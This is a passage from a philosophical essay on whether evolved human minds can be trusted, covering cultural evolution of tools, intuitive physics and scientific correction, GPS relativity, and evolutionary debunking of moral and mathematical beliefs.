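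The link between good theories and fast wheels does not show that the theories made the wheels faster. Later participants inherited better designs as well as better theories. Also, anyone looking at a fast wheel can write that the weights should be close to the axle. That belief is true and useful, but a person can hold it without knowing why it is true.

### Improvement with nothing to understand

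In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex controlled how much there was to understand instead of trying to measure understanding. They recruited 900 people online for two experiments and put them in chains of five. Some adjusted the weights on a simulated wheel. Others moved four sliders without knowing that a wheel was involved, and earned exactly what the same arrangement would have earned on the wheel. For the rest, the computer had shuffled the payoffs at random among the arrangements, so participants could learn nothing useful about one arrangement from the result of another.

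Payoffs rose along the chains in all three groups. Luck and a record of past results can be enough to produce such a rise. If payoffs were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best of five random arrangements would earn 83 on average, and the best of 25 would earn 96. A chain that kept its best arrangement would improve even if nobody in it could explain why.

This does not contradict the theorem about world models, which applies to agents that succeed at many different goals. The chains had only one goal, and one good arrangement was enough to achieve it.

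Reasoning still helped. In the first experiment, people who used the sliders earned about 11 pence more per attempt, out of a maximum of 40, when the payoffs followed a pattern than when they were random. But many people began with a symmetrical arrangement, which happened to work well on that wheel. In the second experiment, the researchers changed the wheel and the goal to remove this head start, and the advantage fell to about 4 pence, most of which came in the first three generations. A rough idea of what matters is useful when a design is poor, but it may not be precise enough to improve a good one.

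People who knew they were adjusting a wheel did no better than those who saw only sliders. In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, Heyes asks whether "technical reasoning" is a special way of thinking or just ordinary reasoning about physical things. The wheel result favours ordinary reasoning, which gives some support to the third step of the argument from general intelligence, that the procedures people use do not depend on subject matter.

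Nobody in these experiments had to invent a wheel. Saral and colleagues note that creating a new technology may require abilities that improving an old one does not, such as finding a new use for a familiar object or combining ideas from different subjects. The Yanomamö hunters who located an armadillo with a knotted vine did something closer to invention, and random changes to earlier methods would explain it poorly. *Cumulative Culture*, an encyclopedia entry by Derex (2026), treats it as an open question whether cultural improvement depends on causal reasoning or merely benefits from it.

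### Bows and cassava

Students have little reason to care about a wheel in a laboratory, whereas the Hadza of northern Tanzania rely on their bows for most of their meat. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes interviews with 64 skilled Hadza bow makers aged 15 to 77. The researchers asked, for example, whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the string were farther from the bow. They compared the answers with engineering research.

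The bow makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom. Older men did not understand more than younger ones, although boys start making bows as early as age three. A lifetime of making and using a good tool does not seem to teach people everything important about how it works. The interviews may have missed knowledge that the men could use but not put into words, but they are still evidence that people can make a good bow without fully understanding how it works.

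Cassava, a root crop, is a more extreme case. Bitter varieties release cyanide, and the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon make them safe by scraping, grating and washing the roots, then leaving the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a cook who tried this shortcut would think it had worked. But enough cyanide can remain to damage her family's health over several years. Henrich argues that people who process cassava do not understand the purpose of many of the steps, and that the practice works because each generation copies it faithfully.

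A cook who reasoned carefully from her own experience might well drop a step that was keeping her children healthy. The feedback that could correct her comes too late and is hard to connect with its cause, so her reasoning would not be at fault. Copying the full recipe is safer, but it won't necessarily give her any true beliefs about cyanide.

This is also a reason to be cautious about inferring understanding from ancient tools. The Past's *Technological evolution* reports evidence of early poisoned arrows in southern Africa. Högberg regards this as a clear sign that the makers understood cause and effect. They probably knew that the poison helped kill animals, but as cassava processing shows, people can carry out a complicated chemical process without knowing what most of its steps do.

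Copying works only while conditions stay the same. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people often need to know why a technique works before they can adapt it to new materials or surroundings. A family with too little water to wash its cassava could look for a substitute much more effectively if it knew that washing removes a poison. Richens and Everitt's theorem about adapting to changed surroundings supports this. Foragers who moved between habitats therefore probably needed some causal knowledge, even if much of their equipment came from copying and luck.

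### Tinkering and theory

People can develop a technology through small, tested changes if each change brings an improvement they can notice. The wheel may have begun this way. *Reconstructing the invention of the wheel using computational structural analysis and design* proposes a path from simple rollers to a wheel and axle, along which people kept choosing designs that took less effort to use. An early version with wheels fixed to their axle could not turn corners, but this mattered little in a mine.

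Success of this kind is good evidence that a tool works in the conditions where people have used it. It is also evidence that they hold some true beliefs, such as that one cart is easier to push than another. It is weak evidence for their explanation of why the tool works, since they could have made the same tool with a different explanation or none.

The evidence is stronger when people use a theory to design something with no earlier version to copy. Satellite navigation is a good example. A receiver finds its position by comparing how long radio signals take to reach it from several satellites, so the satellites need extremely accurate clocks. According to relativity, a clock in orbit runs at a different rate from one on the ground.

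The first is speed. A satellite of the American Global Positioning System (GPS) travels at about v = 3.87 km per second, and a moving clock runs slow by a fraction of roughly:

v² / 2c² ≈ 8.3 × 10⁻¹¹, or 7.2 microseconds a day

Here c is the speed of light. The second reason is gravity, which is weaker at the satellite's height and makes its clock run fast by a fraction of roughly:

(GM / c²) × (1/R − 1/r) ≈ 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 45.7 microseconds a day

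G is the gravitational constant and M is the Earth's mass, and GM / c² is about 4.4 millimetres. R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and r is the satellite's distance from the Earth's centre, about 26,560 km. Together, the two effects should make the satellite's clock gain 45.7 − 7.2 = 38.5 microseconds a day. Light travels about 11.5 km in 38.5 microseconds.

In 1977, the United States launched a test satellite with the first caesium atomic clock to go into orbit. Some of the people involved doubted that the effect was real, so engineers installed a correction that they could switch on later and ran the clock without it for about 20 days first. It gained 38.2 microseconds a day, compared with the 38.6 predicted by a more exact calculation than the one above. Engineers now set GPS clocks to run slightly slow before launch, so that they keep the right time in orbit.

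A phone's ability to navigate a city is much weaker evidence for relativity than this measurement, because engineers could have measured the drift and corrected it without knowing its cause. The common claim that GPS positions would go wrong by 11 km a day without the correction is also exaggerated. The satellites' clocks would all gain time at nearly the same rate, and a receiver already has to calculate the error in its own clock, so most of the shared error would cancel out.

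The drift supports relativity because physicists calculated it in advance, to within about one percent, and could easily have been wrong. Newton's physics predicts no drift, since neither speed nor height affects how fast time passes. Nobody had adjusted the theory of relativity over many generations of satellites until it gave the right answer. By contrast, a student in Lille could build an excellent wheel with a false theory, because the previous student had already found most of the answer.

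Even success of this kind supports a theory only under the conditions tested and to the precision of the test. Newton's theory of gravity is not exactly true, but it was accurate enough for engineers to plan the flights to the Moon. Satellite clocks test relativity only in the fairly weak gravity near the Earth. Cosmologists use the same theory to reconstruct the early universe, so the clocks give some support to a belief about the early universe that made no difference to any forager's survival. But conditions then were far more extreme, and cosmologists need other evidence that the theory holds in them.

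## Intuitive physics and how science corrects it

The engineers who planned the flights to the Moon relied on Newton's laws of motion. Under the first law, a moving object continues in a straight line at constant speed unless a force acts on it. Many people who have thrown and caught things since childhood believe otherwise, as psychologists can show by asking them to draw the path of an object leaving a curved tube.

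### A ball leaving a curved tube

McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980), in *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, asked university students to draw the paths of moving objects. In some problems, the students had to draw the path a ball would take after being shot through a curved tube lying flat. The tube's wall pushes the ball sideways while it is inside, but nothing does after it leaves, so the correct path is a straight line.

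The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* describes a study in which 47 students, 32 of whom had taken at least one physics course, drew the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. When the tube was C-shaped, 33 percent wrongly drew the ball continuing along a curve, and 51 percent did so when it was a spiral. McCloskey and colleagues report that over half of the students had misconceptions about motion, including many who had taken physics.

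The mistakes follow a pattern, and Scientific American's *Intuitive Physics* (1983) compares them to a theory that scholars held in the three centuries before Newton, in which an inner force, or impetus, keeps a moving object going. A ball that has gone round a spiral would then carry a curved impetus. Hecht and Bertamini (2000) mention a related belief that moving objects fall straight down when someone lets go of them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a cannonball dropped from a flying blimp. If the blimp is 300 metres up and moving at 15 metres per second, and we ignore air resistance, the ball falls for √(2 × 300 / 9.8) ≈ 7.8 seconds. It keeps its forward speed as it falls, so it lands about 117 metres ahead of the release point.

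The belief about curved paths may come from watching living things. Dye (2013) cites research in which people walking out of a spiral maze followed a curve, and college students thought a ball would do the same. If that is the source, the students are wrongly applying a belief that is true of people to a ball.

### Catching a ball and describing its path

Jennings and Davies (2017), in *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, compared how people predict the path of a ball leaving a spiral tube with how they catch it. One group of students drew the path on paper, and 62.5 percent got it wrong. Another group looked at a real tube and chose from six printed paths, and did even worse. The last group had to catch a real ball as it came out, reaching late and fast, and was the most accurate. The number of physics courses students had taken made no detectable difference.

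The scoring exaggerates the contrast, though. Any curve drawn on paper counted as an error, while a reach counted as correct if the hand was within an inch of the ball's true path. The device was 44 cm across. If the tube's curve was that wide at the exit, a ball that kept curving at the same rate would travel about 10 cm before it was an inch off the straight line. A student who expected a curve could therefore have passed by reaching for the ball within that distance of the tube.

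Jennings and Davies cite experiments in which people catching falling balls tensed their muscles at the right time, and more for a heavier ball, but then told the researchers that heavy balls fall faster. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, found that adults were better at picking out a ball's true path when they saw it in motion than when they saw still pictures.

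A baseball outfielder can catch a ball without knowing how balls move, by running so that the ball seems to travel in a straight line at a steady speed. This brings him to the right place without any estimate of where the ball will land. In virtual reality, fielders can catch balls whose paths break the laws of physics, which nobody could do by predicting the path from those laws. So skill at catching is evidence that people accurately perceive where a ball is now, but weak evidence that they have true beliefs about trajectories. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* explains this gap between skill and belief in a similar way, arguing that people have several systems of knowledge about physics, some more accurate than others, and use different ones for different tasks.

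The false belief does cause errors when the task is unfamiliar. In an experiment that Jennings and Davies describe, people had to push a puck so that it would slide through a slightly curved, C-shaped path. A straight push would work, but a quarter of the participants showed signs of trying to make the puck curve. Making a problem more familiar can reduce such errors. People who got the spiral wrong when it contained a ball mostly got it right when the researchers described it as a garden hose with water in it. They seem to have remembered what water does but not applied it to the ball. This counts against the claim that human reasoning does not depend on subject matter.

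### False intuitions in trained minds

People may keep their wrong intuition even after a physics course teaches them the right answer. Jennings and Davies report that when physicists had to draw the ball's path as quickly as possible, they too reverted to drawing curves.

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, looked for the same effect across ten scientific subjects. They asked 65 college students to judge 200 statements true or false as fast as they could without losing accuracy. The intuitive and scientific answers agree for half of the statements, such as "The Moon goes round the Earth", and conflict for the other half, such as "The Sun goes round the Earth". If learning a scientific theory erased the intuitive one, the conflict should make no difference.

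| Subject | Correct when intuition and science agree | Correct when they conflict | Extra time when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 0.15 seconds |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 0.17 seconds |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 0.24 seconds |
| Matter | 90% | 61% | 0.40 seconds |
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 0.60 seconds |

Accuracy fell in all ten subjects. In mechanics it fell to the level of guessing, which may only mean that many students had never learned the theory. The delays are better evidence, because even among correct answers they were statistically significant in nine subjects, including mechanics. Some of the delay may come from the wording, since it is hard to write statements that differ only in whether intuition gets them right. For example, "a moving bullet loses height" is an odder sentence than "a moving bullet loses speed".

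Shtulman and Valcarcel also argue that the conflict was greater for subjects people learn late, such as evolution, than for those they learn as children, such as fractions. The accuracy scores support this, but the response times don't. They report a longer delay for the late subjects, yet their averages for the individual subjects imply a shorter one, about 0.30 seconds compared with 0.38 for the early subjects. A later version of the study with 150 students, described in Scientific American, again found slower and less accurate answers when intuition and science disagreed.

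Experts show traces of the same conflict. Young children deny that plants are alive, and Shtulman and Valcarcel cite an experiment in which Yale biology professors were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as living than at classifying animals as living. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2012), in *Professional Physical Scientists Display Tenacious Teleological Tendencies*, studied explanations that give natural things a purpose, such as that trees exist so that animals have shade. Physical scientists explicitly reject such explanations, but they accepted more of them when they had to answer quickly, though fewer than college students did. According to the British Psychological Society's summary of the research, humanities academics did no worse than the scientists. Long education of any kind seems to help people suppress the intuition, with scientific training adding little.

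Brain imaging is consistent with this. According to *Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas*, areas involved in inhibiting responses are more active when people reason about counterintuitive science, presumably because they have to suppress the intuitive answer first. This resembles the finding that intelligent people avoid some biases only when something alerts them. The experiments measure the intuitions scientists start from, but the reliability of science depends on what scientists do in the much longer time before they publish.

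### How physicists corrected the error

Medieval scholars who believed in impetus had seen as many moving objects as Galileo had, but in the early seventeenth century he measured the motion. A falling ball moves too fast to time by eye, so he rolled bronze balls down a gently sloping groove and timed them by weighing the water that ran out of a vessel during each roll. In twice the time, a ball covered four times the distance. This gave him a mathematical rule for falling, which he combined with steady horizontal motion to work out that a projectile follows a parabola.

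Galileo thought that an object rolling without friction would go on for ever along the curve of the Earth's surface, so even he kept a version of the idea that undisturbed motion can be curved. Descartes corrected this error in 1644, writing that a body left to itself tends to move in a straight line, and Newton made this principle his first law in 1687.

Newton could also test the law where nobody had any intuitions. If undisturbed motion is straight, something must be bending the Moon's path. The Moon goes round the Earth in T = 27.3 days at a distance of r = 384,400 km, which requires an acceleration towards the Earth of:

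4π²r / T² ≈ 0.0027 metres per second per second

The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on the ground. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon's acceleration should be 9.8 / 60², or about 0.0027 m/s², which matches the acceleration calculated from its orbit. Newton's contemporaries could check the arithmetic and the astronomers' figures without sharing his intuitions or trusting his judgement.

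Boudry and Vlerick describe scientific theories as the work of many people who cooperate and build on earlier generations. Mathematics and writing let them store and process more than a single mind can hold, and instruments such as telescopes detect things that the senses cannot. A person may keep the old intuition all her life and still work with a theory that contradicts it.

### From common sense to science

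Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, consider whether this success gives us a reason to trust science if evolution shaped the minds that produced it. They answer with a "Milvian bridge", an argument that true beliefs about a subject are linked to evolutionary success closely enough to make it reasonable to rely on our evolved faculties for that subject. The name comes from the battle of the Milvian Bridge in AD 312, because people traditionally credited Constantine's victory to the truth of his Christian beliefs.

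Wilkins and Griffiths think that truth and fitness are directly linked for common-sense beliefs, such as that there are other people and solid objects nearby. They reject the idea that selection favours fitness instead of truth. Some frogs signal to each other by waving a leg, and biologists can sensibly ask whether selection favoured waving because it is quiet or because it works beside noisy streams. It makes no sense to ask whether the reason was that it works beside streams or that it increases fitness, since working beside streams is how it increases fitness. Finding out what is true can likewise be a way of increasing fitness. Like Fales, Wilkins and Griffiths argue that an organ that uses as many of the body's resources as the brain must do something useful, and they find it hard to see what that could be other than tracking truth.

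Getting to the right place is useful too, and the outfielder manages it without a true belief about the ball's path. But he does have to see correctly where the ball is, and this is the sort of modest common-sense truth that Wilkins and Griffiths need.

Evolution gives us no direct reason to trust our scientific beliefs, because none of our ancestors survived by doing calculus or predicting the behaviour of particles. Wilkins and Griffiths argue that it gives us an indirect reason. Scientists defend their conclusions and methods with data and arguments, which people can examine with the same faculties they use for everything else. If we can trust those faculties in ordinary matters, we can also use them to find where they go wrong, as when someone measures the lines in a visual illusion, and to adopt methods that work better.

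Boudry and Vlerick similarly object to Plantinga's step from unreliable faculties to unreliable science. They think it rests on a "foundationalist fallacy", the assumption that if the foundations of knowledge are even slightly shaky, everything built on them must fall. People can instead start with weak evidence for several claims and become more confident in all of them as they find that the claims support each other. For example, biologists accepted Darwin's theory even though it contradicts two strong intuitions, that species have fixed essences and that complex living things must have a designer.

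A simple calculation shows when shaky foundations can be enough. Suppose 11 observers independently answer a yes-or-no question and go with the majority.

| Each observer is right | The majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 25% of the time |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 70% | 92% |

Boudry and Vlerick are correct that the observers need not be very reliable. But the observers do have to be better than chance, since pooling the answers of people who are usually wrong makes the result even less reliable. Plantinga's most extreme conclusion is that our faculties may be no better than chance, so the charge of a fallacy does not refute him by itself. It has to be combined with the separate reasons for thinking that selection made people fairly reliable about everyday things.

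### Blind spots that everyone shares

The calculation also assumes that the observers make different mistakes. Scientists read instruments with evolved eyes and judge criticisms with evolved brains, so a fault they all share could survive the checking. Suppose each observer is still right 70 percent of the time overall, but on one question in ten they all have the same false intuition. The majority of 11 is then right only 88 percent of the time, and adding observers cannot raise this above 90 percent.

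The belief in curved motion came close to being a shared fault of this kind, but physicists overcame it because where a ball goes does not depend on anyone's intuitions. A good experiment lets people check by looking what they would get wrong by intuition. To settle the question about the tube, a researcher can draw a straight line and a curve on the floor and see which one the ball follows. She still uses her evolved faculties, but only to judge where an object is, which people do very reliably.

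This method has two limits. Someone has to think of an alternative to test, and the difference has to be large enough to detect. Newton assumed that time passes at the same rate for everyone, and so did his critics. A forager who ran at 5 metres per second for 70 years would fall behind a resting friend by about 0.3 microseconds, so nothing in ordinary life could have exposed the mistake. The assumption lasted through two more centuries of measurement and criticism, until physicists found that it conflicted with their theory of light. There may be other equally wrong assumptions that no one has thought to question. Philosophers call this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

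### Whether science rests on a lucky accident

One such assumption may be the belief that facts generally have explanations. *Disputas fronterizas en torno a la posibilidad del conocimiento* (Jiménez-Rolland, 2026) examines an argument by the philosopher Christophe de Ray that this belief poses a problem for scientific realism, the view that our best scientific theories truly describe a world independent of our minds.

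1. Scientists mainly reason by inferring that the best explanation of the evidence is true.
2. This makes sense only if facts generally have explanations.
3. People believe that they do because of an innate intuition.
4. The intuition would have helped our ancestors just as much if it were false of the world as a whole.
5. So if it is true, our having it is a lucky accident, and anyone who realises this should stop relying on it.

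A realist accepts the theory of evolution, which supports step 4, but scientists reached that theory by the reasoning in step 1. If the argument is sound, realism undermines itself.

Step 4 is plausible. A hunter has to know that tigers tend to come back. It makes no difference to him whether events in other galaxies have explanations, or even whether anything deeper explains the habits of tigers. Abraham Graber and Luke Golemon argue similarly about scientists' preference for simple theories. People had this preference long before they had any approximately true theories, so it cannot have evolved because it picks out true theories.

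Jiménez-Rolland replies that both arguments depend on disputed accounts of how scientists reason. Philosophers disagree about what makes something an explanation, and scientists value simplicity only if a theory still fits the evidence well enough. Both arguments also cover only individual reasoning as a possible source of science's reliability and omit the social organisation of science.

The origin of an idea also matters less once people can test it. Launonen and Visala, in *Milvian Bridges in Science, Religion, and Theology*, give the example of the chemist August Kekulé, who arrived at the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake that caught its own tail. Dreams are not a reliable way to learn about molecules, but experiments later confirmed the structure. They also discuss Taylor Davis's view that scientific theories go through their own selection process, in which communities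 keep the theories that predict accurately. If Davis is right, this process explains why surviving theories predict well, whatever our intuitions evolved for.

### Predictions that could have failed

A false theory can predict well, and a community could keep one because it fits everything people have observed so far. Realists therefore put most weight on new predictions, like the one about the satellite clocks. In 1846, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's laws to attribute irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to the pull of an unknown planet, and he calculated where that planet should be. Johann Galle searched there with a telescope and found Neptune on the first night, within one degree of the calculated position. A random guess along the band of sky where the planets move would come that close about one time in 180. Realists argue that such success would be an extraordinary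 coincidence if Newton's theory had nothing right about what moves the planets.

De Ray can answer that this is circular. Inferring that a theory is true because its truth would explain its success is another inference to the best explanation, and it assumes that the success has an explanation. This answer is fair if the realist wants to prove that facts in general have explanations, because no list of successful predictions could prove that to someone willing to regard them all as coincidences.

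But scientists can assume less. They can look for an explanation of one particular thing, derive a new prediction from it and test it. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, but astronomers never found it. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the oddity without one. Physicists have even accepted that some events may lack the kind of explanation people expect. Standard quantum theory gives the chance that a radioactive atom will decay in the next hour, but no reason why it decays at one moment instead of another. De Ray's claim is only about facts in general, so it allows for exceptions like this, but they show that scientists can restrict the intuition when the evidence goes against it.

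The discovery of Neptune also makes it harder to explain the success of science by habit alone. A hunter who digs where he sees insects may only be relying on the fact that armadillos have turned up in such places before. Nobody had found a planet from irregularities in another planet's orbit, so Le Verrier had no such record to rely on. He used a theory about an unseen cause to tell Galle where to look. This is good evidence that people can find truths well outside the conditions in which their minds evolved, at least on subjects where they can see a false theory's predictions fail.

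## Moral, mathematical and metaphysical beliefs that experiment cannot correct

If Le Verrier had been wrong about Neptune, Galle would have looked for the planet and not found it. No observation like this could correct someone who was wrong about whether we owe more to our own children than to strangers, whether infinite sets exist, or whether anything supernatural exists. People think about these questions with the same brains they use for astronomy, and some philosophers believe this is enough to make their answers reliable.

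### A dilemma about moral truth

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that a realist who accepts evolution will find it hard to explain how anyone could know these truths.

Street starts with the observation that most people share values we would expect natural selection to favour. People tend to think that they have a reason to do what helps them survive, that they have greater obligations to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. A species with the opposite values would soon die out. Street thinks selection shaped simple tendencies, such as feeling drawn to feed one's young, rather than finished moral judgements, and that these tendencies influence what people decide when they reflect. If humans had evolved to be more like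 lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, people would probably think differently about infanticide. She presents this history as informed speculation. The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge* objects that much of the literature treats evolution's influence on the content of moral beliefs as obvious.

A realist has to explain how these evolutionary pressures are related to moral truth. If there is no relation, Street says, we could reach moral truth only by luck, like sailors who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides carry the boat.

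The realist could answer that there is a relation, because recognising moral truths helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Street replies that another explanation is simpler and clearer. Judging that one ought to return a favour helped people because it led them to return favours, just as a reflex helps by pulling a hand away from a hot surface. This explains why the judgement is so common without assuming that it is true.

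An explanation of why it was useful to believe there was a leopard in the grass has to mention leopards, because the belief mostly wasted energy when there weren't any. But parents who think they ought to feed their children will leave more descendants whether or not they really ought to. The best replies to Plantinga depend on the harm that false beliefs do to those who act on them, so they don't help the moral realist.

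Street's own solution is to give up realism. If moral truths depend on what people value, it is no coincidence that people's values fit them.

### Reason as a package

In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) try to save moral realism by appealing to general intelligence. They accept that Street's argument undermines many moral beliefs, but make an exception for universal benevolence, the principle that people should do the most good overall, counting strangers as much as anyone else. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it equally rational to follow this principle or to pursue only one's own good, and he never managed to decide between the two.

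Selection would hardly favour universal benevolence, since people who did as much for strangers as for their own children would tend to leave fewer descendants. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that people must have grasped this principle by reason. Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, quotes their explanation that the ability to reason "comes as a package". Our ancestors needed reason to solve problems of survival, and selection could not remove the parts that are good for advanced mathematics or ethics without removing useful parts too. They also think this settles Sidgwick's problem of the conflict between self-interest and universal benevolence, because evolution can explain why people believe in pursuing their own good.

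Hauskeller objects that the package explains how people could have come to grasp moral truths, but doesn't show that they have. If universal benevolence is a by-product of reasoning, we can explain why people believe in it without assuming that it is true. Many false beliefs have no survival value either. People need to be able to count to think that 13 is unlucky, and avoiding the number probably never helped anyone survive, but this is no reason to think that it is unlucky.

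Evolution also probably does not explain egoism any better than it explains universal benevolence. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argues that selection would favour people who care about their relatives as well as themselves, with some bias towards themselves. Egoism, the principle that our only reason to do anything is our own good, is as far from this as complete impartiality. An egoist can add that a belief may be both useful and true. Mathematical ability is useful, but nobody doubts that 7 + 5 = 12 for that reason.

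In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) raises a more serious problem. Universal benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally, but applying it also requires knowing what is good for people. The most obvious starting point is that suffering is bad, and hardly any belief has a clearer evolutionary explanation, since animals that enjoyed being injured would have had few descendants. If an evolutionary origin is a reason to give up special concern for our own children, it is also a reason to give up the belief that suffering is bad, and universal benevolence would then give us no guidance.

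De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that if evolution undermines every theory of well-being equally, we are left with whatever other reasons we had for preferring one theory to another. Kahane compares this to members of a cult who disagree about why their leader is great, and then discover that they believe in the leader's greatness only because someone brainwashed them. They should not resume their disagreement. A utilitarian could reply that people know suffering is bad from how it feels, but this reply relies on introspection, which faces its own debunking argument.

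### Whether reflection can correct evolved values

The philosopher William FitzPatrick, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, defends a broader range of moral beliefs. Physicists and topologists use mental abilities that evolved among hunter-gatherers, but they have trained them, and what physicists believe about quantum fields depends on reasons rather than ancestral instincts. FitzPatrick thinks people can do the same in ethics. Someone who learns that evolution has disposed her to favour her own group can decide that this is unfair and try to correct for it. Some people conclude that everyone should stop having children, and it is hard to see how selection could have led them to that.

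Darwin suggested in 1871 that if people lived like hive-bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. FitzPatrick objects that if the bees could reason, they could ask whether their traditions were right.

Street expected this reply. She argues that people who reflect on their values have to test some of them against others, so if evolution has contaminated all of them, people are sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. FitzPatrick answers that she has not shown the contamination is that widespread. A realist can say that people believe human trafficking is wrong because they have noticed what makes it wrong, such as the suffering it causes. Noah McKay, in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking*, sides with Street on this point, arguing that moral reflection depends on an evolved grasp of moral properties that people have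 before they reflect.

FitzPatrick is right that reasoning can lead people far from what selection favours, but this does not show that it leads them towards the truth. One person may reason her way to the view that nobody should have children, and another to the view that everyone should have as many as possible. Both have moved away from ordinary instincts, and at least one of them is wrong. A physicist could do an experiment and a topologist could look for a proof. In ethics, people mostly have to rely on whether their beliefs fit together. Street's examples show how little this can settle, since it is repugnant but not inconsistent to believe that we should repay kindness with harm and favour strangers over our children.

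### A metronome, three geese and a written note

Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, restates the debunking argument in four steps.

1. There is good reason to think that selection shaped our moral sense mainly to make us cooperate, and not to give us true moral beliefs.
2. If moral realism is true, this origin is evidence that our moral sense is unreliable, unless we can confirm its results in some other, more trustworthy way.
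3. We have no other way to confirm them.
4. If our independent evidence suggests that a way of forming beliefs is unreliable, we are no longer justified in holding the beliefs it produces.

It follows that if moral realism is true, nobody's moral beliefs are justified. Koon takes this as a reason to reject realism.

To support step 2, Koon imagines that a physicist gives Pete a black box and tells him that it detects "morphic resonance fields". Pete has never heard of these, but the box clicks from time to time and he is pleased with it. Then he learns that the manufacturer built it as a metronome. Pete should stop trusting the box, even though he has no idea what the fields are like. Koon's general reason is that things suited to one purpose are useless for most others, just as a heart pumps blood very well but can't do arithmetic.

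This reason is weaker if moral beliefs come from general intelligence. Selection may have favoured general reasoning because it worked on many different problems, so people may be able to use it on problems that no ancestor faced. Koon concedes in a note that his argument might fail if moral beliefs came entirely from a process that isn't specific to any subject. But he thinks nearly every ethical theory has to assume that other people's lives have value and that we should sometimes act against our own interests. If people accept these assumptions only because they made our ancestors cooperate, even flawless reasoning from them won't make the conclusions trustworthy. So Graham's question about "the faculty which gives data" is still the right one to ask about ethics.

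Step 4 depends on the requirement that the evidence be independent. Koon gives the example of Alex, whose colleague tells him that she has put a drug in his coffee that makes half the people who take it hallucinate geese. On the way home he sees three geese. He reasons that he can't be hallucinating, because he can see that the geese are there. This reasoning fails because his eyesight is what is in doubt. Koon thinks realists make the same mistake when they argue that a moral sense that evolved for cooperation is reliable because cooperation is good. He admits that the requirement is the least secure part of his argument, since some philosophers think people may weigh all their evidence together, including the evidence in doubt.

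Reading, in contrast, passes the test in step 3, because anyone can check it by writing a note, giving it to a friend and asking the friend to read it back. People invented writing too recently for selection to have had much effect on reading, and Koon regards reading as a by-product of our ability to understand speech. The note test is therefore a good answer to people who distrust every by-product of evolution. It also shows the weakness of the package argument. Even if reading, physics and ethics are all by-products of the same abilities, people know they can trust the first two because they have checked the results.

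### Logic without numbers

The philosopher Joshua Schechter asks how people could be reliable about logic if logical truths, like moral ones, do not depend on what anyone thinks. He separates how our deductive reasoning works from how we came to reason reliably. In a 2013 paper, he argues that natural selection could in principle explain the second, because reasoning correctly gave our ancestors an advantage. A forager who knew that the river was too deep to cross after rain, and that it had rained, might drown if he concluded that it was safe to cross.

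Selection can favour true beliefs about logic even though logic could not have been different. It only needs creatures to differ in how they reason, and bad reasoning leads to false conclusions about things like rivers. A valid rule also works for every subject, because its form alone ensures that true premises never lead to a false conclusion, whether they are about rivers or galaxies.

Evolution could also have given people rules that are only nearly right, such as the rule that a part is always smaller than the whole. This is true of a pile of fruit, but it can fail for infinite collections. The even numbers are only part of the whole numbers, yet we can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on without leaving any number out. In this sense there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. Mathematicians had to discover this by reasoning, because experience with fruit would never have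 revealed it.

It is less clear that selection explains why people are right about mathematics. Suppose there is one lion behind a bush and another behind a second bush. A forager who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 will be more careful than one who believes that 1 + 1 = 0, and it is tempting to say that his belief is useful because it is true. Clarke-Doane (2012), in *Morality and mathematics*, questions this. The forager needs to know that there is a lion behind the bushes, that there is another one, and that there are no more. If L(x) means that x is a lion behind one of the bushes, we can write this as:

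∃x ∃y (L(x) ∧ L(y) ∧ x ≠ y ∧ ∀z (L(z) → z = x ∨ z = y))

In words, there is a lion x and a different lion y, and every lion there is either x or y. The formula refers only to lions, not to numbers. So even if numbers did not exist and "1 + 1 = 2" were not literally true, the forager would be just as well off believing that 1 + 1 = 2.

Clarke-Doane therefore argues in *Debunking Arguments* that if such arguments undermine our moral beliefs, they undermine our mathematical beliefs too. He thinks people miss this because they confuse arithmetic with logic, or reliability with justification. For example, physicists cannot do without mathematics, which may justify believing it but does not explain how people came to be right about it. This weakens the case for moral knowledge that de Lazari-Radek and Singer base on a comparison with mathematics, because a sceptic can accept the comparison and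 doubt both moral and mathematical knowledge.

Clarke-Doane asks whether learning about the origin of our moral or mathematical beliefs can be a reason to give them up if it is no reason to think they could easily have been false. Arithmetical truths could not have been different, and natural selection would probably have led any intelligent forager to count lions as we do, so our elementary arithmetical beliefs could not easily have been false. Basic moral truths may be equally fixed, but Street's comparison with lions suggests that our moral beliefs could have been very different.

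### Checking proofs and choosing axioms

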